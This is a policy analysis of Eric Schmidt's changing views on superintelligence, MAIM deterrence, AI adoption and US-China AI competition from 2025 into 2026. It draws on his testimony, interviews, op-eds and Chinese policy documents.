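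For the civilian economy, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments subsidise chip factories at home, because Western countries depend on Taiwan for advanced AI chips and many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at ten per cent or more. It also recommends easier immigration for AI scientists. It proposes legal duties for AI agents, such as taking reasonable care and not lying, to make it easier for people and companies to deal with them. To spread the gains from automation, it suggests a tax on AI services with rebates, or giving every citizen control over a portion of computing power.

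They offer little advice on how a hospital or an ordinary manufacturer should learn to use AI well, which is the central problem for diffusion authors. They doubt that retraining could keep pace with automation, whereas Ding wants a large pool of trained engineers. They suggest measuring economic strength by the share of advanced chips made domestically and the share of GDP that comes from AI. The second measure would partly reflect adoption, but it could also rise because a few large companies sold a lot of AI.

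*Superintelligence Strategy* treats adoption as important but puts deterrence first. At the end of the chapter on MAIM, it tells readers that they have finished its principal idea and may skip to the conclusion. They would then miss the chapter on competitiveness, which contains nearly all the advice on adoption.

### Objections to MAIM

MAIM soon attracted critics, including Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND think tank who was thanked in the original paper's acknowledgements. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several of them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja had worked closely on the original paper, while Schmidt did not sign the reply. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. The objections below are presented as he and Khoja describe them.

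Several critics object that MAIM has no clear red lines. A state can be deterred only if it knows roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they did name one, a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but the automation of a lab's research is much less visible than a national blackout. It can also happen gradually, with no obvious day on which the lab crosses the line.

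The difficulty of observing progress is therefore more serious. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can see little of each other's AI work and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. David Abecassis argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

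But elsewhere in the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja need the process to be fast. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a developer might gain an overwhelming lead "only shortly after" it starts research at machine speed. Their two replies are compatible only if the process is fast enough to leave rivals behind and slow enough for them to notice and stop it. A few months might meet both conditions, but nobody has good evidence for that timescale.

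Critics also fear that MAIM would cause the conflicts it is supposed to prevent. A government with poor intelligence might attack too early, or attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack even if no one had written about MAIM. They think inspections and agreed stages of response would make such attacks less likely. This is a good answer if the stages exist and both sides trust them. Until then, a state that follows only the advice to improve its means of sabotage makes the situation more dangerous.

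Rehman and his colleagues raise a different objection, that the threat of sabotage gives a determined state little reason to stop, since it would lose its project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is more modest than the original claim that states would see a bid for sole control as futile, although Hendrycks and Khoja still doubt that any state would press on at all costs.

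Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation on which nuclear deterrence depends. Hendrycks and Khoja, who also play down the nuclear comparison that gave MAIM its name, reply that it does not need retaliation because a state would disrupt a threatening project before completion. Their example is American action to stop Iran developing nuclear weapons. This example fits poorly with a theory of stable deterrence, since the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites three months earlier. Iran also had no comparable power to stop an American programme, so the threat was not mutual. MAIM is more convincing as a reason why a Manhattan Project would be dangerous than as a reliable way to prevent one.

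### Electricity and the race in Congress

On 9 April, about a month after the paper appeared, Schmidt testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as did Wang (Iyer, *Transcript*, 2025). In the official record, chairman Brett Guthrie says the hearing grew out of a talk Schmidt gave at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, his last book with Henry Kissinger (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). Guthrie summed up Schmidt's message as the United States against China, and "who will win the war for AI". *Genesis* is mostly about human control over AI, so either Schmidt's talk was more about rivalry than the book is, or Guthrie focused on the part that suited his committee.

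"We are in a race, and we must win," Schmidt (2025) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*. He called the American lead fragile and said that China was "out-organizing us as a nation". His main request was for electricity. Companies were discussing data centres that would each need one to five gigawatts, or even ten. According to R&D World, he told the committee that an average American nuclear plant produces one gigawatt. Another witness, the former deputy energy secretary David Turk, cited a projection that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, compared with 4.4% in 2023.

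In his written testimony, Schmidt also explained why he thought electricity could decide who reaches AGI. An AI can check its own answers in mathematics and programming, without waiting for real-world experiments as it must in biology, so it can produce new problems, solve them and train on the results. Schmidt expected such systems to improve themselves by "relying only on electricity", and then to help with discoveries in fields such as physics and economics. If he was right, a country with enough chips but too little power would fall behind in AI self-improvement as well as in everyday AI services.

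Schmidt wrote that it was difficult to predict when AGI would arrive, but in person he told the committee that AI might surpass human intelligence within ten years and that the United States needed "to get there first". The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) presents this as a call to win the race to superintelligent AI.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper. Schmidt and his co-authors had just described their strategy as a move away from "winning the race to superintelligence" and towards deterrence, and had warned that a rival would sabotage a country that tried to build superintelligence first and alone. His written testimony does not mention MAIM, although it calls for talks with China on shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. He could reply that he opposed a secret government project to dominate the world but supported ordinary competition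 between companies. Still, a Chinese official who read both texts would have little reason to trust that distinction.

Schmidt said little about adoption in his testimony. He asked for American leadership in "research, development, and deployment" without explaining how deployment should happen. He again asked for strong Western open-source AI, with safeguards. He also revived a proposal from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for a small White House technology council, ideally led by the vice president, to coordinate government agencies and work with companies.

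### The July interview

Schmidt also gave a TED talk that spring calling AI underhyped. When asked about that claim on the Moonshots podcast, he said that AI is a learning machine, and that a business whose machine learns faster pulls ahead until it reaches a natural limit, which he thought was electricity rather than chips. In the March paper he and his co-authors had treated chips as the main source of economic power, but the two views are compatible. The United States had the chips but lacked power, while China had plenty of power. He said it would be "one heck of a race" if China got the chips too.

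The Singju Post published the interview transcript, *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), on 17 July. But one of the hosts mentions as recent news a nuclear power contract that Meta and Constellation Energy announced in early June, so the interview probably took place that month, about two months before the August op-ed.

A host asked whether Schmidt accepted Aschenbrenner's dates of 2026 or 2027 for an explosion in AI capability. Schmidt called this the "San Francisco consensus", his name for the belief in that city's AI industry that self-improving AI and superintelligence are a few years away. He thought it would probably take one and a half to two times as long, so two years would become three or four. His own view was that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year and world-class AI programmers within one or two. He considered specialised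 savants in every field within five years "pretty much in the bag", and expected superintelligence within ten.

He was less sure how the savants would become a superintelligence. Great scientists often take a pattern from one field and apply it in another, and he said current models could not do this. He expected it to be years before researchers knew whether they could fix the problem. He also called the economics of the largest data centres unproven. A company that spent $50 billion on one would need $10 billion to $15 billion in revenue a year just to cover the infrastructure, and most companies did not yet have it. Yet he described the race to superintelligence as "incredibly important", because such a system could do things that people cannot imagine.

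Schmidt then explained MAIM in his own words, which is better evidence of his views than a jointly written paper. He said that if the United States crossed a line that threatened China's sovereignty, China would be tempted to launch a cyberattack to slow the United States down. The United States would need to be able to do the same to China, so that both would be careful. In this version, the threat works because each side can strike the other, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja would soon describe MAIM instead as a one-way act against a dangerous project, with no need for retaliation. Schmidt also assumed that everyone would reach superintelligence at roughly the same time, which he admitted was debatable.

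He admitted that DeepSeek had shown he was "clearly wrong" to say in 2024 that China was two years behind. He now expected countries outside the West to choose open models because they would seem cheaper, and leadership in open source to shift from America to China as a result. He still favoured open source, but worried that if powerful models could one day run on small servers, terrorists and North Korea would have them too, and nobody had a way to control that.

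Schmidt spent more time on adoption in the interview than in his testimony. He expected AI agents to spread first in places like finance and start-ups, and most slowly in government, which he thought had no incentive to innovate. He tells the heads of traditional companies that they already employ people who know what to do with AI and need to find them. But he thought it would take twenty or thirty years for work to change fully across the economy. Driverless taxis had taken more than two decades to get from the first research contests to daily use, because the technology was hard and governments regulated it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would agree with almost all of this, but not with Schmidt's expectation that superintelligence would arrive well before the change was complete.

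He used the phrase "national emergency" twice in the interview. He first asked when biological and cyber threats from AI would become one. Later, while discussing falling birth rates, he said it was "a national emergency to use more AI in the workplace" so that people could be more productive and better paid. The security argument took up much more of the interview, but by early summer he was already describing slow adoption as an urgent national problem.

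### The five questions, March to July 2025

| Question | The March paper | Schmidt's own statements, April to July |
|---|---|---|
| What is the prize? | Superintelligence, and possibly a monopoly on power | Superintelligence, faster science and great wealth |
| When does it come? | No date | Savants in every field within five years, superintelligence within ten |
| Is the lead lasting? | It might be, unless rivals sabotage the leader first | Uncertain, since all may arrive at about the same time |
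| What is China pursuing? | Strong AI and its own chip supply; it would resist an American monopoly | World leadership in AI by 2030, with heavy state spending and open models |
| What should the United States do first? | Build deterrence, then control chips and compete through adoption and industry | Expand the electricity supply and get there first, while using more AI at work |

Schmidt's answer about a lasting lead fits poorly with what he told Congress. In November 2024 he had said that a lead of even a few months could grow. But when he explained MAIM, he assumed that the United States and China would reach superintelligence at about the same time. In that case, neither would gain a decisive advantage, getting there first would be worth much less, and more would depend on how well each country used the AI it had.

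## The August 2025 op-ed against the fixation on AGI

On 19 August 2025 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.", an op-ed by Schmidt and Selina Xu, a technology analyst who writes about AI in China. *NYTimes on AI* (2025), a blog post from the same day, quotes it at length. Schmidt and Xu argue that nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive, and that Silicon Valley's preoccupation with it is alienating the public. They also think this preoccupation leads American companies to neglect the AI they already have. As a result, they argue, the United States may fall behind China, which concentrates on using existing AI.

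Part of their complaint is about money. They describe the industry's method as "build at all cost", with data centres that can cost more than $100 billion, signing bonuses above $100 million at Meta, and Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly burning through $1 billion a month. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected the cost of training a leading model to reach $10 billion or even $100 billion within two years. Yet a month earlier Schmidt had complained that the United States was building too little power capacity for AI. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the country was expected to need another 92 gigawatts, roughly the output of 92 nuclear plants, and was building essentially none. The two complaints are compatible, because people need electricity to use AI as well as to train it, but the first is an argument for restraint and the second for building more.

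Schmidt and Xu object to being "solely fixated" on AGI, but they do not ask anyone to give up frontier research. Their last line is "as the frontier advances, so should our uses of the technology". This is a large concession, because a few companies had to spend heavily on the frontier to produce the models that the two want hospitals and schools to use, and better models will require more such spending. Schmidt and Xu are arguing for a different balance between frontier research and use, and the headline, which newspaper editors usually write, goes further than the text.

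### The survey of AI researchers

Schmidt and Xu accept that AI was already better than the average person at many cognitive tasks, and that by the summer of 2025 it could write code like a junior developer. But they say science "has yet to find a clear path to building intelligence that surpasses humans". Their main evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, in which they write that more than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought current approaches unlikely to lead to a breakthrough.

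The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research that AAAI (2025) published that March. In the report, a panel of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. According to van der Weij's summary, 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

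That question is narrower than the op-ed's paraphrase. It was about whether scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within five years, because someone might find the missing idea. The wording was also ambiguous by 2025, when companies were improving their models both by making them bigger and by training them on problems with checkable answers. Some respondents may have counted that training as scaling and others as something new.

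The number of people behind the 76% is also uncertain, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on physical AI (AI built into machines such as robots and vehicles). In the chapter on physical AI, the panel warns that such respondents are self-selected. If the AGI questions drew the same share as the reasoning questions, the 76% would be about 200 people, not the roughly 360 the op-ed implies.

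Their research interests also mean they are not a neutral panel. Of those who estimated how much symbolic AI (the older tradition based on explicit rules and logic) human-level reasoning would require, 62% thought at least half. People with that view would naturally doubt that larger neural networks were enough, though they may be right.

According to van der Weij, 77% of the survey's respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The excerpts do not include this answer, but it fits the op-ed better than the 76% figure because Schmidt and Xu are arguing about priorities. The 76% figure supports their claim that the timing is uncertain, but it is not evidence that AGI is far away.

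### The public and the tools it already has

Schmidt and Xu contrast Silicon Valley technologists who "issue doomsday warnings" with Chinese companies that are putting AI into products. Xu later discussed the op-ed's themes on a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns against harmful technology. The host, Tristan Harris, cited a Pew study in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a Reuters poll in which 71% feared that AI would cause permanent job losses.

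Neither figure shows that talk of AGI is to blame. People who fear for their jobs may be afraid of the workplace adoption that the op-ed recommends. Harris suggested that narrower AI would assist more workers than it replaced, which would help Schmidt and Xu's case, but he offered this as a possibility, not a finding.

Schmidt was also in an awkward position to complain about doomsday warnings, because The Week (2025) had called his own paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", a "chilling warning" when it came out in March. The magazine said the warning did not come from "the usual cabal of Luddites, Cassandras and doomsayers". If such warnings put the public off AI, his paper must have contributed.

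The claim about neglected tools has better support. Schmidt and Xu write that people can already get many of AGI's supposed benefits, in fields such as science, education and health care, through "careful refinement and use" of existing models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite figures showing that many Americans had tried generative AI but used it for little of their working time, which also suggests that the tools are underused. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adapt, a hospital that starts redesigning its work around today's models will probably finish with much better ones. That is a good reason to start early, but it also makes the choice between existing and future AI less sharp than Schmidt and Xu suggest.

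### What China's AI+ initiative contains

The op-ed's main example of a government policy that puts use first is AI+, China's national programme to build AI into industry, services and government. Schmidt and Xu correctly say that it began in 2024, but it was then little more than a slogan. The premier's 2024 work report mentioned it only briefly, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the detailed policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), on 26 August 2025, a week after the op-ed.

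The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In farming, for example, it calls for drones, robots and the use of AI in crop breeding. In health care, it proposes health assistants that everyone can use and AI to help with diagnosis. Under the policy, companies should build AI into their strategy and organisation as well as their products, workers should get training in AI skills, and universities may give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. It also calls for test sites where industries can try out applications, and for rules that tolerate failed trials. Much of this concerns the skills and institutions that Jeffrey Ding thinks decide how fast a technology spreads.

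The policy aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It says China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. It does not explain how officials should calculate the penetration rate. The category includes AI-powered phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so China could make substantial progress towards the target by selling new phones, even if no factory changed how it works. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reports that the government added AI-powered devices to its 2026 subsidies for consumer goods, which would raise the rate quickly.

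In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, reads the numbers more as signals than as real targets. She writes that Beijing uses them to show officials and companies where it wants effort to go, while plans for particular sectors and provinces contain the practical detail. One such plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

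Through AI+, the State Council wants to spread AI use, but it also wants basic research, new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. It supports "multi-path technology exploration", meaning that researchers should not all pursue the same approach. Most of these goals suggest that China is still interested in frontier AI.

### Adoption, optimism and the Shanghai conference

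Schmidt and Xu's other evidence on Chinese adoption is a series of examples. Companies are putting AI into the WeChat app, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances. Farmers have competed to improve AI tools for the harvest. Alibaba's Quark became China's most downloaded AI assistant, partly because it can help with medical diagnosis. These examples, including the download ranking, show that Chinese companies are trying AI in many places, but not how often people use it afterwards or whether they produce more as a result.

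Arcesati is doubtful for similar reasons. Local governments short of cash are joining the AI+ campaign, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and government agencies and state-owned enterprises can be too rigid to use the technology well. She would rather measure output per worker in each industry than the number of robots installed. Ding's older indicators, which put China near fortieth in the world for diffusion, are another reason for caution. There is much better evidence of China's effort than of its results, though CSET accepts that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society.

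The claim about optimism is weaker still. Schmidt and Xu write that the Chinese are more optimistic about AI "as a result" of seeing it in daily life. Their example is the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, where they saw grandparents and young children enjoying the exhibits. On the podcast, Xu said that about 30,000 people filled a sold-out exhibition centre, where they shook hands with robots, watched them fight, and looked at AI glasses and educational dolls. She acknowledged that people were steering many of the walking robots by remote control, that some of the robots fell over, and that some of what was on show was hype. Robot games in Beijing, which ended two days before the op-ed appeared, had similar problems. The New York Times report, also excerpted in *NYTimes on AI*, describes teams from 16 countries and footballing robots that tripped over one another.

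A crowd at an AI exhibition is a poor sample of Chinese opinion, since people who dislike AI would not buy tickets. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment and appeared on the podcast with Xu, also questioned the surveys and said the case for Chinese optimism tends to "rely a lot on anecdotes and vibes". He did not deny the optimism, but he traced it to improvements in Chinese life that began before AI+. He said incomes had risen ten- or twentyfold since about 1980, when information technology began to enter ordinary life. When he lived in China in the 2010s, mobile payments let people buy a train ticket at New Year without queuing from early morning.

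If Sheehan is right, Chinese people already liked new technology before generative AI arrived, which makes AI easier to introduce there. The op-ed would then have the causation at least partly backwards, and American companies could not win the same goodwill just by copying AI+. His account still leaves some room for Schmidt and Xu's hope that useful applications would start a "flywheel" of public enthusiasm, because mobile payments seem to have done something like that in China.

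The enthusiasm may not last. Xu said youth unemployment had reached 20% to 25% before the government stopped publishing the figure, although she was unsure how much young people connected it with AI. Sheehan recalled that Chinese policy scholars in early 2024 ranked unemployment second to last among about eight AI risks, but he was hearing more concern about it by the time of the podcast. China's new five-year plan of March 2026 mentioned AI's effect on jobs several times.

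Schmidt also spoke at the Shanghai conference, three weeks before he criticised Silicon Valley's obsession with superhuman AI, and asked for limits on such AI. According to Tang (2025), in *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules*, he called for international agreement on whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn autonomously. He warned that there was no way to ensure AI "plays by the rules", and cited Henry Kissinger's opening to China as a reason to think the United States and China could agree.

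### The op-ed beside the March paper

A column published that week, which a blog reposted as *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025), said that Schmidt, a "longtime A.I. booster", had "shifted gears". The columnist linked the op-ed to a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI was not "a superuseful term", and treated both as part of a decline in enthusiasm after GPT-5's disappointing reception. The idea was already circulating in Washington, where a 30 July commentary from the think tank CNAS (2025) had praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan and said that the country lacked evidence-based strategies for deployment and adoption.

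How far Schmidt had shifted depends on the text one compares. "Superintelligence Strategy" is the obvious choice.

| Question | "Superintelligence Strategy", March 2025 | The op-ed, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the prize? | Superintelligence, and possibly a monopoly on power | The benefits of existing AI in science, education, health care and industry |
| When does it come? | No date for superintelligence | AGI at an uncertain date; many of its benefits now |
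| Is the lead lasting? | It might be, unless rivals sabotage the leader first | Wide use can feed on itself by winning over the public |
| What is China pursuing? | Strong AI and its own chip supply; it would resist an American monopoly | Wide use of existing AI, with far less interest in surpassing humans |
| What should the United States do first? | Build deterrence, then control chips and compete | Apply and adapt the models it has |

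The last row is mostly a difference of emphasis, and one person could believe both positions. The March paper had already treated adoption as decisive for national strength, and a government can control chips and deter rivals while companies put AI into hospitals. The two texts also address different readers, since the March paper advises governments on how to avoid a war over superintelligence and the op-ed tells technology companies to make themselves more useful.

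"Superintelligence Strategy", which Schmidt co-wrote in March, and his August op-ed with Xu agree that the United States should not bet everything on getting to superintelligence first, but they give different reasons. The paper argued that superintelligence would be so powerful that rivals would sabotage anyone who tried to take it alone, while the op-ed argued that it was too uncertain to justify neglecting everything else. The op-ed is harder to reconcile with Schmidt's testimony to Congress in April that the United States needed to "get there first".

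The disagreement about how near AGI is goes deeper. The March paper gives no date, but in the summer interview Schmidt expected superintelligence within ten years. He could still have expected it while admitting in the op-ed that nobody knew how to build it, since in the same interview he was unsure how current models would get there. But anyone who read only the op-ed's statement that science had no clear path would hardly guess that Schmidt expected superintelligence within a decade. Xu may have been more sceptical than he was, and a joint text has to satisfy both authors.

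The two texts' accounts of China are also in tension. The March paper's theory of deterrence, MAIM, assumes that Beijing would see an American bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The op-ed describes China as "far less concerned" with building such AI. Both can be true, because a government may fear a weapon it is not trying to build. But if Chinese leaders did not take superintelligence seriously, they would have little reason to watch for an American project or to risk a war by attacking one, and the deterrent would be much weaker than Schmidt and his co-authors hoped.

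### Whether China is racing to AGI

Researchers at CSET replied to the op-ed, and to a similar one by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. They partly agreed, because their own research suggested that the American focus on large language models was distracting companies from practical applications and from other lines of research. But they thought that Schmidt and Shanahan had misread China, which "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and, in their view, is pursuing practical applications at the same time.

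CSET lists several routes to AGI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek build large language models like the American ones. Other researchers copy features of the brain, or combine AI with interfaces that connect brains to computers. CSET puts the most stress on physical AI. A robot that moves through the world gets endless data, finds out quickly when it is wrong, and can share what it learns with other robots. Leading Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, think this is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. The idea also has support elsewhere, with 75% of the AAAI respondents who chose to answer on physical AI agreeing that embodiment was important for the future of AI research.

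This objection is serious because it undermines the op-ed's contrast between building AGI and using AI. Schmidt and Xu saw robots in Shanghai as a sign that China cared about applications. If CSET is right, using those robots across a city may also be a form of research towards AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed the argument that December in a longer CSET report, *China's Embodied AI*. They recommended that the United States consider approaches to AGI beyond larger language models, monitor Chinese progress, and test China's claims against benchmarks. Monitoring and testing are sensible because a scientist's belief that robots will lead to AGI is evidence only of what the scientist is trying to achieve.

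Chinese interest in other routes may also be self-interested. China is behind on language models and short of the chips they require, so it has an obvious motive for saying that another route is better. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the argument against language models "self-serving" and increasingly common. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, by 20% in software engineering.

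Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, take the opposite side in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and regard current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. It is unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI as Americans define it. At the time, the leaders had not made it a national target, and the two researchers saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing wanted AI to move the economy away from cheap exports.

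Unlike Schmidt and Xu, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the threat of a Chinese AGI to argue for more energy and less regulation. They see an opportunity to cooperate with China on AI risks. The op-ed still treats the two countries as rivals, warning that America may fall behind China at using AI. A reader could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say about China's aims without sharing that worry.

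On the podcast, Xu's comments were closer to The Wire China than to CSET. "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit," she said of the Chinese. She noted that the AI+ policy does not mention AGI, and said that most companies outside a few labs such as DeepSeek were thinking about applications and hardware. She also cautioned that it was hard to know what China's top leaders thought. Sheehan agreed about the government but said that DeepSeek's founder seems to believe in AGI much as Altman does.

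Sheehan's best argument rested on China's limited supply of chips under American export controls. A government secretly saving chips for one enormous project would not tell officials all over the country to use them in clinics and factories. He did not rule out a hidden data centre in western China, but he thought Beijing's instructions to its own officials were better evidence than speculation. He acknowledged that the argument depends on how many chips such a project would need.

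China's focus on applications may also be partly a necessity. Venture capital investment in China had fallen every year since 2021, according to Sheehan, and Xu said that much of the funding for training frontier models had dried up. The op-ed presents the Chinese approach as a wise choice that Americans should learn from. If shortages explain much of it, China might behave more like Silicon Valley if it had more money and chips. That became a practical question when the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to vetted Chinese customers, though Arcesati reports that self-reliance remained Beijing's priority.

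### What 2026 added

In March 2026 China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy until 2030. One of its many passages on AI is a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. So although AI+ never mentions AGI, as Xu pointed out, the same is no longer true of Chinese policy as a whole.

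However, the promise takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Trivium China interprets the word "explore" as a sign that the government is not yet convinced that larger models are the only way forward. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* adds that the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without everything that Americans read into "AGI". The newsletter finds that the plan mostly continues AI+, often in nearly the same words, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

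Chinese companies had not fallen far behind in the meantime. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reported that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 strongest language models on 10 March, second only to the United States, and found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" by comparison. This supports CSET's point that a country can apply AI widely and still build strong models. It also shows that a plan is an incomplete guide to what a country is doing, since DeepSeek wanted AGI without a national target for it.

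The two sides of the dispute were partly answering different questions. CSET asked whether China pursues AGI at all, and the plan's sentence about several "paths" fits its answer well. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke asked whether China is racing, and a promise to explore, with no date and no visible dedicated budget, is not a race. The op-ed's cautious claim that China is "far less concerned" with surpassing humans still looks defensible for the central government, but it is less accurate for DeepSeek or for scientists who hope that robots will lead to AGI.

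American writers moved in different directions. In January, *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argued that the United States and China were on different paths and competing in many areas at once, so there would be no single finish line. But in August CNAS, which had published the commentary against the fixation on AGI a year earlier, released *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on how AGI would affect competition between the two countries. It examined what would follow if AGI arrived, leaving aside whether and when it would. Schmidt and Xu had cited that uncertainty as a reason to concentrate on existing AI, but the report treated it as a reason to prepare for AGI as well.

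## Schmidt's position from September 2025 to late 2026

On 24 September 2025, five weeks after the New York Times op-ed, Schmidt appeared on the All-In podcast with the investor Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. According to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025), he said he had believed that the US and China were competing on equal terms, including on AGI. "They're really doing something more different than I thought," he said of the Chinese, who were taking AI and "applying it to everything", such as consumer apps and robots. Selina Xu, his co-author on the op-ed, did not take part in the conversation, so the op-ed's view of China was evidently his as well as hers. He acknowledged changing his mind about what China was doing, but not about what AI might become.

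Schmidt thought American limits on chip exports and a shortage of capital had slowed China's pursuit of AGI. That would make China's focus on products partly a necessity, rather than simply a wise choice, as the op-ed had presented it.

He also worried about open models. He said China was competing with "open weights and open training data" while American companies mostly kept both closed, and he expected countries around the world to adopt Chinese models as a result. He overstated how open the data was, since DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model but not its training data. Open weights are enough to support his argument, though, because they let a foreign company run a model itself.

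Schmidt still expected superintelligence, but not from existing methods alone. In November he returned to the Moonshots podcast with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and a host asked him when superintelligence would arrive. The reply was that "we probably need another algorithmic breakthrough" first (Moonshots Podcast, 2025). The transcript does not label the speakers, but the words are probably Schmidt's because the host had addressed him and the reply mentions Li. They are also consistent with his doubt that summer about whether models could apply a pattern from one field to another.

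### Several contests at once

Schmidt used both the race and diffusion framings in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an essay he wrote alone and published in Time on 11 December 2025. He describes "multiple overlapping contests" instead of one race. The United States and China compete with each other, Europe tries to lead through regulation, the Gulf states are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and open models compete with closed ones everywhere.

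In this essay Schmidt again treats AGI as worth pursuing, writing that it could shift the global balance of power and bring unprecedented economic growth. In August he and Xu had criticised the industry for building "at all cost", but now he mentions the labs' "extraordinary sums" without criticism. He wants the United States to consolidate its lead by fixing the energy shortages that limit computing. He gives adoption just as much space, asking companies to train their workers and to make powerful models accessible to small and midsize businesses, a group that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence largely neglected when he chaired it. He also wants the country to regain leadership in open-source AI.

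He ends by warning that America's greatest risk is "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". Jeffrey Ding describes a failure of this kind in Japan, which won markets in electronics but adopted computers too slowly. But the warning holds only if AGI resembles the computer. If AGI instead gave its owner the kind of decisive advantage that "Superintelligence Strategy" described, the country that won the frontier could dictate terms to countries that were better at using ordinary AI. Schmidt writes both that AGI could shift the balance of power and that building the most powerful systems "matters little" if other nations deploy them better. Both can be true if AGI gives a country power only once many people and companies use it, but he never argues for that.

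His advice to compete "on all fronts" also avoids the op-ed's hard choice between concentrating on AGI and doing the work that companies neglect as a result. He does not say what the country should give up if it runs short of electricity, engineers or money. The advice is easier to defend as a division of labour, since the government can fix the grid while the labs build models and other companies train their staff.

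The essay's main evidence that China is ahead in adoption is a poll by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 60% of employees in China used AI at least weekly, against 37% in the United States. Schmidt links to the findings but doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question. The weekly measure also counts an employee who has a chatbot translate one email every Friday the same as an engineer who works with one all day. And a poll in China can easily reach too many urban office workers and too few people in factories or on farms, where the government most wants AI to spread. The figures are better evidence than the crowds at the Shanghai exhibition that Schmidt and Xu had described in August. They suggest that a larger share of employees in China use AI regularly, but they don't show that Chinese firms produce more because of it.

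His other figure is less reliable. He writes that China's AI+ initiative "targets 90% integration across key sectors by 2030", but the State Council's target is for the spread of smart devices and AI agents, which is much easier to achieve than integrating AI across whole sectors.

### Physical AI

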